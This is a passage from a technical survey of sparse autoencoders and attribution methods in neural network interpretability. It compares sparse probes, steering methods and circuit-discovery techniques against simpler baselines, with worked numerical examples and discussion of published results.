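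Apparent stability can also come from how the runs are set up. The archetypal SAE seemed unusually consistent across runs because every run began from the same dictionary. When Brzozowski and Chung initialized the runs independently, the advantage disappeared.

### When a dictionary is identifiable

Identifiability, meaning whether training could ever find the right dictionary, depends on assumptions, as it does for disentanglement. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and researchers can rarely check this assumption.

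Under that assumption, one useful condition from compressed sensing is the restricted isometry property. Roughly, it requires a layer to nearly preserve the distances between the sparse codes it stores, so two different codes never give almost the same activation. The earlier example h = f₁ − f₂ fails this condition if both features can be present, because a red square and a blue circle both give 0. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses the condition to compare networks. Two networks can store the same sparse features in different arrangements. If they do, both arrangements satisfy the condition, and an exact recovery method is available, then the recovered latents are identical apart from their order and signs.

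One test of the idea used small networks that compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds arranged the features differently, and few neurons in one had a close match in the other. With 16 or 32 neurons, SAE latents matched much better across networks than neurons did. With 8 neurons they matched worse, possibly because the two networks had stored different features. This is good evidence that SAEs can undo superposition when the data fit their assumptions. But the theoretical guarantee covers exact recovery of feature values, while an SAE must also learn the directions, and its fast encoder is only approximate.

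Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that even if the process is not linear, one can still separate groups of hidden variables according to which measurements they affect. For example, if temperature affects two instruments and pressure affects only one, a learner trained to use few links between variables and measurements can separate temperature from pressure. Variables that affect the same measurements may stay mixed. The theory also requires an invertible process, so it does not directly cover a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions.

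Other work tries to make ordinary SAEs more consistent. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that standard SAEs are likely to learn different dictionaries in different runs. They propose two versions of an "identifiable SAE" that slightly change the TopK design and its training. They report lower reconstruction error and better agreement between runs, and find that the learned dictionaries approximately satisfy the restricted isometry property, which makes the codes nearly identifiable.

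If there is one right dictionary, runs that find it will agree, but runs can also agree on a wrong one. In the example of "short", the absorbed dictionary has a lower penalty than the correct one and reconstructs the activations equally well. A training method that reliably found the lowest loss would select the absorbed dictionary over the correct one, so every run would produce a "begins with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short".

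## Whether sparse features help to predict, control and discover

Researchers can check whether latents are useful without knowing a language model's true features. If SAEs divide activations into meaningful parts, then classifiers, edits and searches that use those parts should do better than simpler methods that don't.

### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained ordinary probes on these activations. For the sparse probes, they passed the same activations through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression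 on only those. They hoped that restricting a probe to a few meaningful latents would make it less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods with one that also included sparse probes. For each task, they chose each toolkit's best method by AUROC on validation data, as someone with several methods available would, and then measured it on test data. Under normal conditions, they chose a sparse probe from the larger toolkit for 14 tasks, and that toolkit's average test score was slightly lower than the smaller one's. The larger toolkit also did no better with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, they compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and the sparse probe again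 had no advantage.

Sparse probes also generalized worse to new kinds of text. One task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was active on the English phrase but not on its French equivalent.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value across a text's tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once they let the ordinary probe combine tokens too, by learning how much weight to give each one. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

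### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results in March 2025 for a practical task, recognising when a user wants to do harm. Some of their harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to get round a model's refusal. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as instructions to count the words in a harmful request. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises not in the training data.

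Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A single latent could not fit the training data at all. About 20 latents fit it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse than one on the raw activations, so the SAE had apparently discarded relevant information, and using only 20 latents was not the whole problem.

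Even a good SAE may do little to improve a classifier. In the earlier example, where one number stores both "red" and "square", a ReLU latent recovers "red" much more accurately than a linear reading does. But separating the two features doesn't improve the AUROC, which depends only on how the images are ranked. If each property occurs with probability 0.05, both readings rank a random red image above a random non-red one between 97 and 98 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

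Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to audit models, made a related objection when the DeepMind results came out. He argued that sparse probes might not generalise better even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, and that the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that such a large gap still counts against SAEs, because it means either that they failed to find the right concept or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Marks's objection limits what the results show about the latents, but an ordinary probe is still the better choice for someone who has labelled examples of harmful requests.

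Marks would consider the test fairer if a person read the latents' descriptions and removed the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. In two tasks, using only the top-ranked latent raised the score on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the score had dropped when the texts changed.

### Steering against prompts and simple vectors

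AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model mention a given concept. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, the model must answer a question, such as where to go today, while mentioning a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model scores the answer for fluency, relevance to the question and inclusion of the concept. To steer with an SAE, Wu's team found the latent that best predicted the concept and increased its value. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, as did fine-tuning the model on examples.

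The way the team picked latents may have put the SAE at a disadvantage. Dana Arad and colleagues found almost no overlap between the latents that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output, so the latent that best predicts a concept may be a poor one for producing it.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests control over the language of an answer. It has 70 questions in 32 languages, and each method must make the model answer in a chosen language whatever the language of the question. The difference-of-means method takes the average activation on texts in the target language, subtracts the average for the source language, and adds the result to the model's activations at a fixed length. The SAE version does the same with latents and then decodes the change. The overall score for each language is the harmonic mean of two others, one for using the right language and one for relevance.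 These are the averages for six of the eight methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Overall | Right language | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw activations | 84.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 54.8 | 88.5 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 | 34.0 | 85.2 |
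| Difference of means, SAE latents | 42.3 | 29.5 | 74.3 |

The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 is weaker evidence about latents than it seems. Let D be the SAE's dictionary, with one direction per column, and let b be its constants. If the SAE reconstructed every activation exactly, the average activation for each language would be b plus D times the average latents. The difference in average activations would then equal D times the difference in average latents, so both methods would push in the same direction. The gap must therefore come from reconstruction errors or from differences in how the benchmark applied the two methods.

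The benchmark applied the two methods at different layers, 20 for the raw activations and 25 for the SAE, and public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. It lists a strength of 5 for both methods. This sets the length of the push for the raw activations, but for the SAE it sets the length of the change in the latents, and the length of the resulting push depends on the dictionary. The paper's text also gives 15 as the best strength for the SAE, which contradicts the 5 in its list of settings. A push that was too weak could explain why the model so often failed to switch languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues also conclude that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the SAE.

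This version of SAE steering changes many latents at once, so it does not show how well changing a single latent works either. *CLaS-Bench* mentions a study by Cheng-Ting Chou and colleagues in which changing one latent produced the desired language in up to 90 per cent of cases. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the model. On Aya-Expanse-8B, which had no public SAEs, an instruction in English scored 90.2 and the difference of means 83.1.

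Other attempts at control have had mixed results. Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge by fixing the values of related latents, but simpler methods worked better. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who had few labelled examples, had more success using latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case involving a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

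### Keeping the reconstruction error

When researchers edit a latent, they need to make sure that the SAE's own errors don't cause the change in output. Suppose they encode the activation h as the latents z, change these to z′ and give the model b + Dz′ instead of h. The model then loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, as well as receiving the edit. To prevent this, they can calculate the error e = h − (b + Dz) and add it back:

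h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Only the edits to the latents now change the activation. If z′ equals z, the activation stays exactly as it was.

In the earlier dictionary with three directions in a plane, two features each had strength 1, but the encoder gave their latents values of only 0.5. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction therefore halves the activation before any latent is edited. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this, but setting the first latent to zero then removes only half of its feature. The other half remains in the error, so a small change in the output is not good evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

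An edited activation may also be unlike any the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing the edit with other changes of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

### When an edit uses the wrong pathway

Even a well-controlled edit can change the output through a mechanism that the model never uses by itself. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 for activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one input to another. It happens when the patched direction combines two components, one that follows the concept but does not affect the output and another that affects the output but is normally inactive.

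For example, suppose an image classifier has an activation of three numbers, (c, d, a). The activation is (1, 0, 1) for red images and (−1, 0, −1) for blue ones, and the score for "red" is a + 2d. Colour normally affects the score only through a. The score doesn't depend on c, even though c varies with colour, and d is always 0, though changing it would change the score.

A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes c and d. The value along this direction is 0.71 for a red image and −0.71 for a blue one. Copying the red image's value into the blue image adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, 1, −1). The score rises from −1 to 1, the score of a red image, but only because the edit activates d, which no real image does. The value of a has not changed. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the network stores colour along this direction. Copying c and d separately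 would reveal the mistake, since neither changes the score alone.

Such a direction could still be useful for steering, which only requires the output to change as intended, but it would be a misleading explanation of how the classifier normally recognises red.

Removing a feature can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a network doesn't use it. If the network stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the network normally uses both.

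### Changing one concept without changing others

Most steering tests measure only the concept researchers want to change. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured four at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for sentiment, domain (such as news or science), voice (active or passive) and tense. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some versions of the data, they made one domain and one sentiment occur together more often, to see whether the SAEs would merge them.

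Most latents were informative about only one concept, so the SAEs scored high on the disentanglement part of DCI. They scored low on completeness because each concept was spread over many latents; a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Ordinary probes matched the labels better than single latents did, unless domain and sentiment were almost perfectly correlated.

These scores suggested that changing a latent would affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent most correlated with each concept value, such as "positive", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data, keeping the reconstruction error. They used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on all values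 of the other concepts. The table shows average scores for data with little correlation between the concepts. The last row is for a type of SAE trained on differences between pairs of sentences.

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A score of 0.25 means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. "Positive" is compared with eight values of other concepts, so each of those would move about half as much as "positive" itself. Some latents were much more selective than the average. On Gemma-2-2B, the best latent of the SAE trained on differences scored 0.80.

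Superposition can cause such side effects even if a latent detects its concept perfectly. With the same three directions, adding 1 along the first lowers the next layer's reading of the second feature from 1 to 0.5. The DCI scores don't measure this because they depend only on when latents are active, not on the effects of changing them.

Mueller and colleagues also changed two latents at the same time. The sum of the separate effects predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every reported case. The result of several edits is therefore predictable, but the edits are not necessarily selective. For example, if one latent raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, changing both raises sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4, even though each latent affects both concepts.

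The size of the edits may explain some of the side effects, since five times the highest training value is far outside the normal range. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text. Still, the results show that a latent that responds to a single concept can affect several when used for steering.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Probing and steering both start with a concept the researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do poorly on these tasks because good alternatives exist, but that they are good at finding concepts the researcher couldn't have named in advance. These concepts can be familiar. For example, most people know what surprise is, but may not know that it makes readers click on a headline.

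Rajiv Movva and colleagues used an SAE to generate hypotheses from large sets of labelled texts, such as headlines with the number of readers each attracted. They trained the SAE on the texts' embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted the number of readers, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or looking for common topics and phrases, and human raters found them more helpful.

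Imperfect latents matter less in this kind of work. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept without using the latent, then check whether the labels predict the outcome. It also doesn't matter whether the latent is one of the network's own features, because the hypothesis is about the headlines. But these checks can only reject bad suggestions, not reveal concepts that the SAE missed, and in the earlier tests with known features, SAEs mostly missed the rare ones.

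Hypotheses about a model's own computation also need to be tested with an intervention. Jack Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second. Interventions on those features supported this. A researcher would have had to suspect such planning before training a probe for it.

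SAEs can also help to compare models and examine training data. Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig used them to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2, and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and colleagues examined human ratings of the kind that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

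### Audits and use by AI developers

Simpler methods can also rival SAEs at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label for 25 per cent of them. Through another latent, they found that the AI texts in a dataset meant to separate human from AI writing ended in a full stop more often. They later found that an ordinary probe would have led them to both problems. However, they did find the problems first with the SAE, and its latents already had descriptions and example texts that people could look up.

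Marks reports a similar outcome from an auditing game, in which investigators look for a flaw that others have deliberately trained into a model. SAEs had seemed useful for this, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Investigators need access to the training data for this search and to the model's activations for an SAE. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that it is still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither, and that those methods avoid the work of training an SAE.

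Marks himself attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where developers know about the problem but have no data that separate it from the behaviour they want. His example is a classifier that learned to predict professions from biographies in which profession and gender were linked. He and his colleagues removed the latents that they judged to be about gender. This made the classifier rely less on gender, and it required no examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. For a less obvious cue there may be no list of words to delete, but another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to collect the data they needed.

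Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority at Google DeepMind, citing their own probing results, other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering, and known faults such as absorption. They suggested that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, and that developers could already monitor models for unsafe behaviour with linear probes, which take little compute. But they kept SAEs as a tool for investigating strange behaviour and faulty data. In their own experiment, they had used sparse probes to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, so the ordinary probes that outperformed the SAEs were trained on data that SAEs had helped to clean.

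## Integrated gradients applied to internal features

Researchers often use activation patching to find which internal units matter for an output. They take two similar prompts, such as "The parents", which calls for the verb "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They then rerun the first (clean) prompt with one unit set to its value on the second (corrupted) prompt. If the unit carries grammatical number, this lowers the logit difference (the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is").

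Each patch needs its own run of the model. The language models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so patching every neuron would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a much faster approximation, which multiplies the slope of the logit difference with respect to each unit by the difference between the unit's values on the two prompts. One backward pass gives the slopes for all units.

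### From one slope to an average slope

The gradient at a single point can misstate the effect of a feature inside a network, just as it can for an input. Suppose a latent z for "plural subject" is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is 2 − ReLU(2 − z). The logit difference rises with z until z reaches 2, then stays at 2. The slope at z = 5 is zero, so attribution patching gives the latent a score of 0, although patching it would lower the logit difference from 2 to 0. Using the slope at z = 0, which is 1, gives a score of 5 instead of the correct 2.

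Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two values. The unit takes the place of the input, and its value on the corrupted prompt takes the place of the baseline. If v(x) and v(x′) are the unit's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the logit difference, the attribution is

A(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∫₀¹ [∂m/∂v at v = v(x′) + α(v(x) − v(x′))] dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for two-fifths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying by 5 gives 2, the true effect of the patch.

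If only one unit changes along the path, then by completeness the exact integral equals the effect of patching that unit. Estimating the integral takes several gradient computations per unit, which is slower than patching. The method saves time only if all the units in a layer change together, and the attributions can then differ from the effects of patching each unit separately.

For example, suppose two latents are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is z₁ + z₂ up to a maximum of 1. Patching either latent alone changes nothing, because the other keeps the logit difference at 1. When both move together along the path, both slopes are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each latent gets 0.5. These attributions correctly divide the effect of patching both latents and show that both carry the information, but they are wrong as predictions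 of the effect of removing only one.

### Connections between components

Researchers often want to know which units matter and how they work together. A circuit is a small part of the network's graph of units and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. In a language model, attention heads and blocks of neurons add their outputs to a running total that feeds into all later layers, so each component can affect many later ones. Edge attribution patching scores a connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output between the two prompts by the slope of the logit difference with respect to the receiver's input.

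*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which replaces that single slope with the average slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. The method interpolates the input embeddings and recomputes the internal activations at each point, so one series of gradient computations covers the whole network.

However, internal units don't usually change at a steady rate when the input does. Suppose a unit's value is α² at position α on the path, and the output is the square of that value. Both rise from 0 to 1. The slope of the output with respect to the unit is 2α², which averages 2/3 over the path, so this method gives the unit 2/3 even though the unit accounts for the whole change of 1. An older method, conductance, avoids this by multiplying the slope at each step by the unit's change in that step, then adding up the results. Lundstrom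 and colleagues describe it as measuring the gradient that flows through a neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider conductance the most principled extension of integrated gradients to internal units, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result, as the choice of any baseline does. "The parents" and "The parent" both contain a noun, so a latent that responds equally to any noun gets zero attribution, even if the model needs it to predict a verb at all. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which different corrupted prompts for the same task led to different circuits. Its own method uses no corrupted prompts. It computes gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and ranks components by how much they contribute to the directions these gradients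 share. On twelve tasks in two small models, the paper reports results comparable to or better than those of edge attribution patching and its variants. However, the evaluation still patches in activations from corrupted prompts, so the scores depend on which corrupted prompts are used.

### Circuits of latents and error nodes

Sam Marks and colleagues applied these ideas to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They computed attributions for each latent and for the SAE's reconstruction error, which they included to keep it from distorting the result. Each latent is a node in the circuit, and so is the error.

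To score a circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to its average value over a dataset. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 when all units have their average values and 3.2 when only the circuit keeps its real values. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.2/4 = 0.8. A second test sets the circuit's units to their average values and leaves all other units unchanged, which should bring the logit difference close to 0.

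These scores don't measure whether people can understand the circuit. For example, if latents account for 0.5 of a logit difference of 2 and error nodes account for the other 1.5, the circuit may be faithful, but most of the effect comes from a part of the activation that the dictionary does not describe.

### Neurons in place of latents

Arora and colleagues asked whether circuits need SAEs. They used the subject–verb agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which has four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they computed attributions in Llama 3.1 8B from 300 pairs of prompts, kept the units with the highest attributions as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

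Arora and colleagues first changed what they counted as a neuron. A block of neurons computes activations, then mixes them into the vector it adds to the running total. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the coordinates of this mixed vector as the neurons. Using the activations before mixing gave circuits of similar quality with about 100 times fewer units. SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits when integrated gradients chose the units.

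They then replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching. This method treats some parts of the network as constants, such as the attention weights for the current prompt, and computes a single gradient through what remains. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. For the earlier product x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), gradient times input assigns 6 to each input, and halving reduces this to 3 each, which matches integrated gradients. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents closed.

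SAEs' earlier advantage on this task therefore came partly from a poor choice of neurons and partly from the attribution method. The integrated gradients attributions used only ten steps, so some of their error may come from approximating the integral with a sum rather than from the method itself. Relevance patching also does not solve saturation in general. In the example with z = 5, the ReLU outputs zero, so relevance patching would also give the latent a score of 0.

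Its advantage was also smaller on larger components. On a benchmark for circuits of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, Arora and colleagues measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. For Llama 3.1, relevance patching and plain edge attribution patching both scored 0.08 on average, and EAP-IG scored 0.10. A variant that moves the internal activations instead of the input scored 0.16, and random selection scored 0.74. Averaging slopes along a path did not improve the average result here, although it would have detected the saturated latent.

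Small circuits are useful for interpretation only if people can understand the neurons in them. Arora and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same kind of question in another model with a form of transcoder. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

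This is good evidence that some neurons have understandable roles, but the researchers chose those 23 by hand and left most of the circuit unexplained. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their results show that a circuit of neurons can be as small and as faithful as a circuit of latents on this task, but not that neurons are as readable as latents. They recommend that new dictionary methods include neurons in their comparisons, which seems right because neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

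### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

A faithful circuit may still reveal little about how a model performs a task, because it could change from one example to the next or contain parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest attributions. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples.

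Consistency was the share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. The specificity test set a circuit's activations to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. The specificity gap was the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop in its accuracy after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Method | Heads and blocks of neurons | Single neurons |
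|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole blocks of neurons. Circuits of single neurons were more specific but less consistent. Their low consistency could mean that the attributions are noisy or that a model uses different neurons for different addition problems, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

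SAE latents did not combine the advantages of both. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of latents were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons. The latent circuits had a specificity gap of 28.3 per cent of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for the neuron circuits. Li and Subramani regard this result as preliminary because it covers only one model.

The two attribution methods also gave different circuits for the same task. Of the large components that appeared in at least one of the two circuits, only 23 per cent appeared in both, an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. No dictionary was involved, so the disagreement between the methods comes from the methods themselves, but it does not show which is more accurate.

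### Latents that matter to a probe and to the model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions for SAE latents with the effects of changing those latents. They used an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They computed attributions for the probes' outputs with integrated gradients, SHAP and gradient times input. They increased each of 116 latents and measured the change in the language model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

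For the neural probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed less with the measured effects. The size of a latent's attribution correlated with the size of its effect at 0.28 for both integrated gradients and SHAP, and at 0.20 for gradient times input. When sign was also taken into account, all three correlations were slightly negative and none was statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they have found the latents that matter.

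The conclusion is sound, but the low correlations are weaker evidence against the accuracy of integrated gradients than they appear. The experiment compares attributions for a probe's output with the effects of interventions on the language model. If the probe uses a latent that the model does not use, a correct attribution for the probe will not match the effect on the model. For the linear probe, all three methods give identical, exact attributions, so a better approximation could not raise the correlation.

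The way the researchers averaged the attributions also made the signs unreliable. For the linear probe, a latent's attribution on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its value and its average over 100 training sentences. The researchers then averaged these attributions over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset, which gives the weight times the difference between two estimates of the same average. For example, if the weight is 2 and the latent averages 0.50 over the 2,000 sentences and 0.52 over the training sentences, the attribution is −0.04. With a different training sample that averaged 0.48, it would be +0.04. The probe's weights, whose signs do not depend on this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

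Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging, but among active latents their signed correlations were still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe. A more direct test would apply integrated gradients to the model's own logit difference and patch the same latents between the same two values.

### Errors of attribution and errors of the dictionary

An explanation of a model in terms of latents can be wrong because the attributions incorrectly predict the effect of changing a latent, or because the latents describe the activation badly. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, ran tests that separate these two errors. An attribution graph records how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in a later layer, based on slopes. Li set one latent to zero and compared the graph's predictions for the next layer's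 latents with their actual new values. The predicted and actual values use the same dictionary, so any difference between them is an attribution error.

Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Removing one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. The usual graph omits these changes because it is built on the assumption that the same latents stay active. Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest scores, and removing an earlier latent changes the scores from 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9 to 5.0, 2.9 and 3.0. The second latent's activation falls from 3.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 3.0, although their scores changed by only 0.1.

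Li corrected the graph by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the largest again. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the typical error from 74 to 12 per cent of the size of the true change. Combining the new selection with slopes averaged along the path, as in integrated gradients, reduced the error further. On SAEs that Li trained, this combination kept the error below 0.5 per cent even when 16 latents were removed at once, compared with 46 per cent for the new selection with a single slope. For one pair of SAEs with an ordinary ReLU, which has no such competition between latents, the original graph's error was only 7.5 per cent.

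The second test put the predicted latents back into the model, kept the old reconstruction error and measured the logit difference for subject–verb agreement. Although the corrected graph had predicted the latents more accurately, it predicted the model's output less accurately. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

In the small example, if the two latents have perpendicular directions, swapping them changes the reconstruction by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. But the scores changed by only 0.1 each, so the activation may have barely moved. If so, the reconstruction error must change by nearly as much in the opposite direction, and a patch that keeps the old error omits that change. A better attribution method cannot fix this, because the dictionary turns a small change in the activation into a large change in the latents.

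The same cutoff makes graphs differ between training runs. Li took two SAEs trained with different random seeds and rewrote the graph from one using combinations of the other's latents. Using all of the second SAE's latents reproduced 85 per cent of the graph, measured by squared size, but using only the active ones reproduced 47 per cent. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the difference. A latent may therefore be missing from a graph only because it fell just below the cutoff in that run.

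Neither of Li's tests would detect absorption. In the earlier example of "short", the "begins with S" latent is inactive, so patching it to zero has no effect and its attribution of zero is correct. The reconstruction can also be perfect. Detecting absorption requires a comparison with something outside the dictionary, such as a probe for first letters.
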